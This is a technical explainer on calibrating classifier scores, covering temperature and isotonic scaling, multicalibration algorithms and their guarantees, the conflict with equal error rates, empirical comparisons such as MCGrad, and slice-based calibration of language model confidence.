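### One rule for every case

Several rules work on the logit of a score *p*, which is the logarithm of its odds, *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a score of 0.9 has a logit of 2.2. Platt scaling replaces the logit *z* with *az* + *b* and converts the result back into a probability. The number *b* moves all the scores up or down, while *a* spreads them out or draws them together.

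Temperature scaling divides the logit of every possible answer by the same number, the temperature *T*. With two answers and *T* = 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The most probable answer stays the most probable, so the model's accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other rule linear in the logits has this property.

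Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never get a lower corrected score. It picks the step function that meets this condition with the smallest squared error. Suppose equal numbers of cases have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the observed frequencies are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The last two frequencies are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression pools them and returns 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular methods.

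Simple rules often work best. Guo and colleagues recalibrated a 100-class image classifier using 5,000 held-out images. Temperature scaling, which fits one number, cut the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling, had 10,100 numbers to fit and raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images.

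A slice has less data than the whole dataset, so overfitting is a bigger risk, even with temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on the data used for fitting, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 100%. In a small slice, a model can easily make no mistakes by chance. One safeguard they describe is to keep the temperature at 1 or above, so that the correction can lower the model's confidence but never raise it.

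None of these rules can correct the two slices from the earlier example, which share a score of 0.7 even though 80% of one and 60% of the other are positive. Any single score would be off by at least 0.1 on at least one slice, and these rules would all leave it at 0.7 because that matches the overall frequency.

A developer can fit a separate correction rule for each slice if the slices don't overlap, but most real slices do. A woman over 80 in Wales belongs to at least three, and their rules could give her three different scores. Splitting the data into every combination of slices avoids the conflict, but 20 overlapping slices can form more than a million combinations, most of them with few cases or none.

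### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration to handle overlapping slices. Let *s* be a case's score and let *y* be 1 if its outcome is positive and 0 if not. The difference *y* − *s* is the residual. A model is multicalibrated on a collection of slices, with tolerance α, if

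$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y-s \mid \text{the case is in } S \text{ and } s=v\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

for every slice *S* in the collection and every score *v*. If α is 0.05 and the collection includes women over 80, then between 65% and 75% of the women over 80 with a score of 0.7 must have positive outcomes. The definition lets a small fraction of each slice, at most α, miss the condition, because some scores may have very few cases.

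The choice of collection affects which errors get corrected. Suppose half the people in a poor district would repay a loan, and a lender gives everyone there a score of 0.5. The scores are calibrated on the district, but reliable borrowers get the same score as their riskier neighbors. If people with steady jobs nearly always repay, adding "people in the district with steady jobs" to the collection forces the lender to give them higher scores.

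If the collection of slices included every possible set of people, the model's predictions would have to be perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead propose including every sufficiently large slice that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded data, such as any combination of four attributes.

### The algorithm

Their algorithm repeatedly finds a miscalibrated group and shifts its scores:

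1. Divide the scores into narrow ranges, such as 0.65 to 0.75.
2. For each slice and score range with enough cases, compare the average score with the share of positive outcomes.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, add it to every score in that slice and range. Set any score that rises above 1 to 1, and any that falls below 0 to 0.
4. Repeat until a full pass finds no gap above the tolerance.
5. Give all the cases in each score range their average score.

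The published version starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but a developer correcting an existing model can start from that model's scores.

To apply it to the earlier example, suppose the two slices are the patients of two hospitals, North and South, and a third slice is smokers, who make up half the patients at each hospital. At North, the outcome is positive for 90% of smokers and 70% of nonsmokers, so the overall rate is still 80%. At South, it is positive for 70% of smokers and 50% of nonsmokers, so the overall rate is still 60%. The tolerance is 0.05.

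| Step | Slice and current score | Cases | Positive | New score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Everyone | 2,000 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.2100 |
| 1 | North, 0.7 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2050 |
| 2 | South, 0.7 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.2000 |
| 3 | Smokers, 0.8 | 500 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1975 |
| 4 | Smokers, 0.6 | 500 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.1950 |
| 5 | North, 0.8 | 500 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.1925 |
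| 6 | South, 0.6 | 500 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1900 |

Both hospitals' scores are calibrated after step 2, but correcting the smokers' scores makes them miscalibrated again. Once North's smokers move to 0.9, the only North patients left at 0.8 are nonsmokers, and 70% of them are positive. Steps 5 and 6 correct this. The algorithm reaches the right score for nonsmokers even though nobody listed them as a slice.

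### Why the algorithm stops

Each correction could in principle undo an earlier one forever. This doesn't happen, because every correction lowers the squared error. Suppose a group of *n* cases has a gap of *d* between its share of positive outcomes and its average score, so its residuals add up to *nd*. Adding *d* to each score lowers the total squared error by

$$\sum (y-s)^2-\sum (y-s-d)^2=2d\sum (y-s)-nd^2=nd^2$$

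The average over the whole dataset therefore falls by the group's share of the cases times *d*². In step 1, this is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 cannot raise the average, because it moves any score outside that range closer to the outcome.

Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If the tolerance is 0.05 and every group contains at least 1% of the cases, each correction lowers the error by at least 0.01 × 0.05², or 0.000025. If the error starts at 0.21, the algorithm can make at most 8,400 corrections.

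The same reasoning suggests that multicalibration shouldn't reduce accuracy much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model can be multicalibrated while raising its average squared error by less than 6α. This guarantee is weak unless the tolerance α is very small. Even α = 0.01 permits an increase of up to 0.06, three times the total improvement in the hospital example. They also prove that if multicalibration changes a model's scores substantially, the change is an improvement.

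### Chance, rounding and search

The calculation assumes that each group's true rate is known, but in practice the algorithm must estimate it from a sample. If the true gap is *g* and the estimate is off by *e*, the shift lowers the group's real squared error by *n*(*g*² − *e*²), so it makes the scores worse whenever the estimation error is larger than the gap. In a group of 50 cases with a correct score of 0.7, chance alone produces an observed gap above 0.05 more than 40% of the time. An algorithm that corrected such gaps would make accurate scores wrong.

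Reusing the same data makes this worse, because each correction changes which cases share a score and therefore which groups the algorithm checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the problem with a method from data privacy that reveals less about the sample, which makes the sample's quirks harder to fit. The algorithm submits its current average score for a group and usually receives only confirmation that the score is close enough. If the score is clearly wrong, the algorithm receives a new estimate with random noise added.

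The width of the score ranges also matters. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) explain in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the usual algorithms treat each range separately, so narrow ranges contain too few cases for reliable estimates. Wide ranges mix cases whose scores need different corrections. Since these algorithms round the scores at every iteration, a poorly chosen width may do more harm as the iterations continue.

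They analyze an alternative that rounds scores only at the end, as the recent tool MCGrad also does. In each iteration, a small model receives a case's recorded attributes and current score, and predicts a better score. The final rounding is still necessary for a guarantee, because without it every case could have a slightly different score, such as 0.70001 and 0.70002. Each score would then belong to a single case, and the observed frequency for that score would be either 0% or 100%.

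Searching for gaps can be slow, because combinations of four attributes may define millions of slices. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning program can replace the slice-by-slice check by looking for any pattern in the residuals. The algorithm then shifts the scores along that pattern. The researchers also prove that a fast way to multicalibrate any model would provide a fast way to find such patterns. Computer scientists believe that finding them quickly is impossible in general.

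### Multiaccuracy, a weaker condition

Multiaccuracy requires only that each slice's average score match its share of positive outcomes, without a separate check on cases with the same score. Its algorithm is the same loop without the score ranges. Because the slices never change, one sample can be used for all the checks.

A model can meet this condition and still give individuals scores that are badly wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 for everyone in a slice, and a model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The average score is right, so the model is multiaccurate on that slice, but every individual score is wrong by 0.5.

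Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study a condition between the two, which requires multiaccuracy on each slice and ordinary calibration on the whole dataset. This condition would rule out the model in the last example if the slice were the whole dataset, but errors in different slices can still cancel out. In this invented example, half the patients at each hospital have a score of 0.8 and half have 0.6. The table entries are the shares of patients with a positive outcome.

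| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.6 | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| South | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both hospitals | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The average score at each hospital is 0.7, which matches the last column, so the scores are multiaccurate. The bottom row shows that they are also calibrated overall. But both scores are wrong by 0.1 at each hospital, and only multicalibration would require correcting them.

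The weaker condition that Lu and colleagues study is still useful. They list several theoretical applications where researchers once relied on multicalibration but the weaker condition is enough. One is building a single set of scores that supports good decisions under several loss functions.

### Measuring multicalibration error

Multicalibration error is usually the largest calibration error on any slice in the collection, but researchers disagree about how much a slice's size should count. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, use a general formula:

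$$\mathrm{MC}=\max_{c,\,w}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,w(s)\,(y-s)\,]\,\bigr|$$

The function *c* selects a slice, and *w* selects or weights scores. For example, *c* could be 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else. If *w* is always 1, the formula measures multiaccuracy. If *w* is 1 in one score range and 0 elsewhere, it measures the gap in that range. If *c* is always 1 and *w* can take any values between −1 and 1, it gives the ordinary ECE of the whole dataset.

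The expectation covers the whole dataset, so a small slice contributes little. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses a related measure, which multiplies each slice's ECE by the slice's share of the data and takes the largest result. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the same tolerance to every slice, whatever its size. The measure from Guy and colleagues falls between these two. It divides each slice's gap by the noise expected in that slice, then multiplies the result by the noise expected in the whole dataset, so when scores are similar across slices, a gap counts roughly in proportion to the square root of the slice's share of the data.

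The choice can reverse the ranking of two slices:

| Weight given to a slice's gap | Half the data, gap of 0.1 | 1% of the data, gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues) | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| Square root of its share (Guy and colleagues) | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Its share (*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*) | 0.050 | 0.004 |

When errors are fully weighted by group size, a reported error of 0.01 can mean the scores are completely wrong for 1% of people. An auditor concerned about a small minority should therefore look at that group's unweighted gap, with a confidence interval because the unweighted figure is the noisiest.

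### How much data multicalibration needs

Adding slices to the collection raises the error in estimating multicalibration only slowly. In Futami and Ishida's analysis, this error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the product of the number of slices and the number of score ranges. With ten score ranges, going from a thousand slices to a million raises the error by about 30%. This assumes that each slice's error is weighted by the slice's size. If every slice must meet the same error tolerance, the smallest slice determines how much data the algorithm needs.

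Reducing the permitted error ε increases the required number of labelled cases far more. The table shows how this number grows as ε shrinks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. All the rates use ECE weighted by slice size.

| Requirement | Cases needed | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 1/ε² | 4 times as many |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized scores | 1/ε^2.5 | 5.7 times |
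| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | 1/ε^2.67 | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Guarantee for the original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |

Ordinary calibration to within a tolerance of ε takes about 1/ε² cases, because giving everyone the base rate is enough and that requires estimating only one average. Multicalibration on a fixed number of slices has the same rate, since the developer can estimate an average for each combination of slices. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that the rate rises to 1/ε³ when the collection of slices grows as ε shrinks, even if it grows slowly. The last row is a theoretical upper limit, so the original algorithm may need far less data on real problems.

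With randomized scores, two identical patients can get different scores, which would be hard to defend in a hospital. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that fixed scores can also achieve multicalibration at the 1/ε³ rate, improving on the best earlier result for them of about 1/ε⁶. For the intermediate condition, however, Lu and colleagues found that randomizing the scores reduces the amount of data needed.

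These cases must also have correct labels, and developers can't use them to train the original model. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, Hansen and colleagues found that setting cases aside isn't always worthwhile. Futami and Ishida offer a partial solution when labels are scarce. In one version, a hospital needs only a sample of confirmed patients, a sample of people it hasn't tested, and a good estimate of the base rate.

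### What recalibration cannot do

Recalibrating a model on a slice doesn't help it tell the slice's positive cases from its negative ones. If the correction keeps the cases in the same order by score, the slice's AUROC doesn't change. A model that ranks patients over 80 no better than chance will still do so after recalibration on that age group.

The order can change between slices, however. In the hospital example, all the patients began with a score of 0.7. After the first two steps, North's patients have 0.8 and South's have 0.6, so a hospital network that treats the highest-risk patients first would start with North's patients. With a threshold of 0.65, every decision for South would change from yes to no.

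Multicalibration can also change how people rank within a slice when the slices overlap. North's smokers and nonsmokers started with equal scores and ended with 0.9 and 0.7. The improvement came from information about smoking that the original score didn't use. Without records of who smoked, the algorithm couldn't have separated the two groups.

Slices that are hard to predict therefore remain at a disadvantage even when their scores are perfectly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that scores in these slices tend to be less extreme, so a program that selects the highest-risk cases may miss people in them. Suppose 30% of the patients in each of two slices are sick. In the first slice, the model gives a quarter of the patients a score of 0.9 and the rest 0.1. In the second, it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones and gives everyone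 0.3. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a program for patients with scores above 0.5 would admit a quarter of the first slice and nobody from the second.

### The conflict with equal error rates

Two slices can have very different error rates even when the model's scores are perfectly calibrated in both. Suppose each slice has 1,000 people, and the model gives each person a perfectly calibrated score of either 0.8 or 0.2. In slice A, 50% of people score 0.8, compared with 20% in slice B. The threshold is 0.5.

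| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| People with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 | 500 and 500 | 200 and 800 |
| Positive cases | 400 + 100 = 500 | 160 + 160 = 320 |
| False positives | 100 of 500 negatives (20%) | 40 of 680 negatives (5.9%) |
| False negatives | 100 of 500 positives (20%) | 160 of 320 positives (50%) |

Among people who should get a no, those in slice A are more than three times as likely to get a yes as those in slice B. Among people who should get a yes, those in slice B are more than twice as likely to get a no as those in slice A. Recalibration can't remove these differences, because the scores are already calibrated.

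Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains the pattern. Let *b* be a slice's base rate and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of yes decisions that are correct. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

In the example, PPV is 0.8 in both slices. The equation gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for slice A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5.9% for slice B. If two slices have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

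Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, using data on 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Given those base rates, if PPVs and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Raising the threshold for "high risk" didn't remove the imbalance.

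The theorem from Kleinberg and colleagues, described earlier, shows the same conflict for average scores. In the example, positive cases average 0.68 in slice A and 0.50 in slice B, and negative cases average 0.32 in slice A and 0.24 in slice B. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that calibration and equal average scores can both hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

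The two results use different definitions of calibration. Chouldechova requires only that the same score imply the same risk in both groups, which suits COMPAS because its scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities. Kleinberg and colleagues also require the score to equal the risk. Neither definition guarantees equal PPVs at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be higher in one group than in the other.

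Treating people with the same score differently can equalize the error rates. In the example, the way that adds the fewest errors is to give a no to a randomly chosen 32% of the people in slice A with a score of 0.8, and a yes to a randomly chosen 8% of those in slice B with a score of 0.2. Both slices would then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 46%. Total errors would rise from 400 to about 536.

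Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates aren't necessarily a sign of discrimination. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city a 20% chance, and both forecasts are calibrated. The mayor of the rainy city could complain that its sunny days got worse forecasts than the other city's. But nobody could have predicted which days would be sunny, and lowering the rainy city's forecast would have misled everyone.

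Chouldechova considers the consequences for the people being labeled. Suppose a "high risk" label adds ten months to a sentence. Among people who wouldn't have reoffended, those in slice A would serve an average of 2.0 extra months and those in slice B 0.6. The people in slice A did nothing to deserve the difference, however accurate the label is. If the label brought help instead of punishment, the same imbalance would favor slice A, because fewer of the people who needed help there would miss out.

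Much of the disagreement depends on why base rates differ between groups. Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder, is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that lowering their predicted risk to equalize error rates would make no sense. They accept that a deliberate correction may be right when past discrimination caused the difference, for example by holding down a group's salaries and making its members less able to repay loans. Calibrated scores would still reflect that difference, because multicalibration matches predictions to recorded outcomes.

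## When does slice-by-slice recalibration help in practice?

Slice-by-slice recalibration is worth the effort if a model's scores are wrong on some slices in ways a simpler correction would miss, and if there is enough data to measure those errors. Researchers disagree about how often these conditions hold. One large study of tabular data found that ordinary training usually left little to correct, while a team at Meta improved most of the live models it worked on.

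### Nine datasets and 45,000 runs

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. In each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping slices, such as Black women, married people over 60, or online comments that mention Muslims. They left out any slice with less than 0.5% of the data.

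They compared each model's original scores with the scores after a simple correction, such as isotonic regression, and after two kinds of multicalibration. One was the original algorithm from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, and the other was a newer family of algorithms from Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao that needs less data in theory. They mainly measured the calibration error on the worst slice, using a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins. The table gives this error for MEPS, a dataset on Americans' use of medical care.

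| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm | Newer algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

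Multicalibration did not significantly improve the neural network, the random forest or logistic regression. It helped the three models that started with poor scores, though isotonic regression helped naive Bayes nearly as much. Some of the remaining error is probably noise. MEPS covers about 11,000 people, so a slice of the minimum size contains about 55 people, only some of whom are in the test set. If everyone in a slice of 55 had a 17% chance of a positive outcome, a perfectly calibrated model's prediction would typically differ from the observed rate by about 0.04.

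The original algorithm has the same result and the same accuracy, 83.5%, in every row. Hansen and colleagues tried setting aside between 5% and 100% of the training data for the correction, then kept the share that gave the lowest worst-slice error on validation data. The identical results suggest that this share was 100%, which left no data to train the original model. If so, the algorithm discarded each model and built a new one from slice membership alone. This lowered the neural network's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

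Results on three other tabular datasets were similar, with improvements of 0.01 or less for models that were already well calibrated. The exception was a dataset of mortgage applications, where multicalibration cut the worst-slice error of the same three kinds of model by 0.03 to 0.07. On that dataset, the neural network's worst-slice error was lowest when Hansen and colleagues set aside 40% of the training data for the correction, but its accuracy was highest when they set aside 10%. Choosing the lower calibration error reduced accuracy by about 2%. They repeated the tabular tests with a second set of slices and reached similar conclusions.

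Multicalibration did better on images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst-slice error in five of six tests. For a model that detects cancer in images of lymph nodes, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a model that rates Amazon reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six tests. For a toxic comment detector, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while multicalibration reduced it to 0.043. The largest of these models had 90 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current language models.

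The multicalibration algorithms were also hard to tune. Across 30 tabular tests, the newer family needed at least 15 different settings to get its best results, and many settings made the scores worse. Trying all the settings took one to two hours for 100,000 cases. Reusing the training data for the correction avoids holding any out, but a model often looks well calibrated on examples it has learned, so the algorithm finds little to correct. On a credit dataset, reuse raised the worst-slice error of many corrected models by 0.05 to 0.1. Hansen and colleagues recommend starting with isotonic regression, which needs no tuning, and checking whether the worst slice is then good enough.

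### Why ordinary training can be enough

Each step of the original algorithm lowers a model's squared error. If training has found the lowest error that a type of model can reach, no correction that this type can represent will lower it further. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) use this idea to prove a theorem about neural networks in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*.

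Suppose a network with *n* nodes is miscalibrated on a slice that a small network with *k* nodes can identify. Adding the small network as a correction gives a network with roughly *n* + *k* nodes and a lower error. The lowest possible error never rises as networks grow, and it can't fall below zero, so adding *k* nodes can lower it by much at only a limited number of sizes. At every other size, the network with the lowest error has almost no miscalibration of this kind left to correct. More precisely, for all but at most (*k* + 2)/α sizes, that network is multicalibrated to within √α on every slice that a *k*-node network can identify.

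The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If *k* is 100 and α is 0.0001, the tolerance is 0.01 and the theorem excludes up to 1.02 million network sizes. Because errors are weighted by slice size, a small slice can have large errors and still meet the tolerance. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network, and it doesn't address how much data that would take. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically makes a model fair.

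The argument also fails for models that are too simple to represent the correction. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the logistic regression with the lowest possible loss may not be calibrated even on the whole dataset.

### Meta's method

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of live models. Users only choose which recorded attributes the method may use. They don't have to list slices, a task that many of Meta's engineers found difficult.

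MCGrad uses gradient-boosted trees, which receive a case's attributes together with the model's current score and learn how far to move the score's logit:

$$F_t=\theta_t\,\bigl(F_{t-1}+h_t(x,f_{t-1})\bigr)$$

Here *F*<sub>t−1</sub> is the current logit, *f*<sub>t−1</sub> is the current score, *h*<sub>t</sub> is the trees' correction for a case with attributes *x*, and θ<sub>t</sub> is a scaling factor close to 1. In the earlier hospital example, every patient began with a score of 0.7 (a logit of 0.85), but 80% of North's patients had a positive outcome. The trees can split on the hospital and add 0.54 to the logit for North's patients, which raises their score to 0.8.

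The new scores form new groups and may be miscalibrated on them, so MCGrad repeats the process with the new score as an input. It stops when the log loss on validation data no longer falls, then refits the same number of rounds on all the data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets of 11,000 to 3.2 million cases, always starting from logistic regression. They measured the worst slice's calibration gap relative to the noise expected in that slice. The table gives the average reduction in this error on the slices Hansen and colleagues used and on a much larger set of automatically generated slices. Jin and colleagues' DFMC method also uses boosted trees, but it runs only one round and needs a list of slices.

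| Method | Slices from Hansen and colleagues | Automatically generated slices |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| DFMC | 51% | 11.9% |
| Original algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

MCGrad had the lowest error on 10 of the 11 datasets for the generated slices and on 5 of the 11 for the listed slices. It reduced log loss by 10.4% on average. On six datasets, the calibration error more than doubled when MCGrad ran for only one round.

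Tax and colleagues ran online trials on one of Meta's platforms, comparing 27 live models that already used Platt scaling with versions that used MCGrad instead. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of the models, and Meta adopted it for those.

On a second platform, they compared models with and without MCGrad in two periods. PRAUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The last three rows of the table show the change in each measure at the cutoff for the worst tenth of models.

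| Result with MCGrad | First period, 120 models | Second period, 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Models with higher PRAUC | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Median change in ECE | −53.8% | −58.2% |
| Worst tenth: log loss | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Worst tenth: PRAUC | −2.07% | −4.85% |
| Worst tenth: ECE | +7.56% | +26.23% |

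Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the data. In some cases, the training and test sets clearly came from different populations. Early stopping can't protect against this, because it relies on validation data that resemble the training data. Tax and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem can occur without any mistake if the population changes after deployment.

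### Why the two studies disagree

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression often does about as well as multicalibration and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The two studies largely agree on the smallest dataset they both used, the medical data in the first table, where MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8%.

Much of the difference comes from the amount of data and the way each team measured error. The tabular datasets in Hansen and colleagues' study had at most about 200,000 cases, while six of those in the MCGrad study had between 600,000 and 3.2 million. If the scores in a slice are all 0.3 and the true rate is 0.31, the gap with 10,000 cases is about 2.2 times the expected noise, compared with an average of about 1.6 times for a perfectly calibrated model. With a million cases, the same gap is about 22 times the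 noise. An algorithm can detect and correct it in the larger slice, and a measure that divides the gap by the noise will show a large improvement. The measure Hansen and colleagues used would show an improvement of 0.01.

The choice of slices also matters. The original algorithm reduced error by 36% on the slices it received but by only 1.4% on the wider set. An auditor who checks only the listed slices would miss most of MCGrad's advantage over DFMC, since the two perform almost equally on those slices. The wider set matters if someone will make decisions about the slices in it.

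The accuracy results differ because Hansen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest calibration error on the worst slice, regardless of accuracy, whereas MCGrad stops when log loss stops improving. MCGrad is therefore much less likely to improve calibration while making predictions worse.

Part of MCGrad's gain, however, comes from adding a second model. MCGrad adds 94 trees per round by default and ran for up to 35 rounds on the public datasets, or about 3,300 trees in total. Trees can find many combinations of attributes that logistic regression misses. PRAUC rose by 8.1% on average in these tests. A correction like Platt scaling couldn't have raised it, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Tax and colleagues did not compare MCGrad with an ordinary boosted-tree model trained on the same data, so we can't tell from their public tests how much of the gain needs multicalibration.

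The live results are better evidence on this point because the 27 models in the online trials were already boosted trees, so a weak starting model is a less likely explanation for their gains. Still, PRAUC rose by 33.4% in one of the four models with detailed results, which suggests that MCGrad's trees captured substantial patterns that the original model had not. On the second platform, the median reduction in log loss was about 1%, far less than the 10.4% on the public datasets. The models there had not been recalibrated before, so a simple correction might have achieved part of the large fall in ECE.

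A sensible first step for a developer using logistic regression is therefore to train a more flexible model and recalibrate it with isotonic regression. MCGrad is more likely to be worth adding if clear calibration gaps remain and the developer has hundreds of thousands of labelled cases.

### Finding where language models are overconfident

Language models answer questions on so many subjects that it is hard to list the slices in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate over- and underconfidence without such a list.

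They start with the residual for each question, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The estimate for a new question *x* is a weighted average of the residuals *r*<sub>i</sub> of earlier questions:

$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)}$$

The weight *K* is larger for questions with similar embeddings. Suppose three earlier questions have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the model had a confidence of 0.8 on each but got only the last one right. The residuals are −0.8, −0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is −0.7, so the model seems badly overconfident on questions like these. A real estimate needs many more neighbors, because single residuals are very noisy.

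The result depends on which questions count as similar. If overconfident and underconfident cases are neighbors, their residuals cancel out. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small network to produce embeddings that make the squared estimates large. Placing every question far from all the others would achieve this trivially, because each estimate would then just be that question's own residual. A penalty for questions with too few neighbors prevents this. On artificial data with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

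They then tested twelve language models on three sets of exam questions and one set of human preferences between answers. In each case they divided the test questions into an overconfident region, where the estimate δ̂ was below −0.05, an underconfident region, where it was above 0.05, and a well-calibrated remainder. In the overconfident region, they multiplied each confidence *f* by 1 − tanh(*a*|δ̂|), choosing *a* on validation data. With *a* = 1 and δ̂ = −0.2, a confidence of 0.8 becomes 0.64. In the underconfident region, they shrank the distance between *f* and 1 in the same way.

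Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often made it worse on the well-calibrated questions. The local correction reduced the error in both miscalibrated regions without this side effect. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where the estimates varied most from question to question. In several model families, that variation was greater in larger models.

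The comparison somewhat favors the local correction because the same estimates were used to define the regions and to make the corrections, although the test questions were new. The twelve models were also base models, without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the results may not carry over to the products people use. The regions don't come with descriptions, so a developer would learn that the model is overconfident on a set of questions but would still have to work out what those questions have in common.

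### Slices based on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) use that text to define slices. Another language model, Gemma4-31B, reads only the reasoning and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, treats several answers as plausible, or corrects an earlier claim.

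Fedorova and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B. To get an initial score, they showed the model a question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The score was the probability the model gave to "True", divided by the total for "True" and "False". They then applied a version of the original multicalibration algorithm with slices based on topic, reasoning, or both.

Computer-security questions show why the reasoning helps. After a correction by topic, answers with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% for the rest. These percentages imply 17 correct answers out of 34 and 48 out of 53, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the example was picked to illustrate the point.

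The table gives the average squared error of the scores on four sets of questions. "One rule" replaces each score with the observed accuracy of all answers with similar scores, whatever their topic.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One rule | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic slices | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
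| Reasoning slices | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning slices to topic slices reduced the error by 4.5% to 15.0%. But a single rule for all answers had already achieved 65% to 86% of the total improvement, which supports Hansen and colleagues' advice to try simple methods first.

Reasoning slices alone did better than topic slices on three of the four datasets. On PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, reasoning slices did worse and left a much larger calibration error on the worst topic. A developer who needs reliable scores on a particular topic, such as medicine, should therefore include that topic as a slice.

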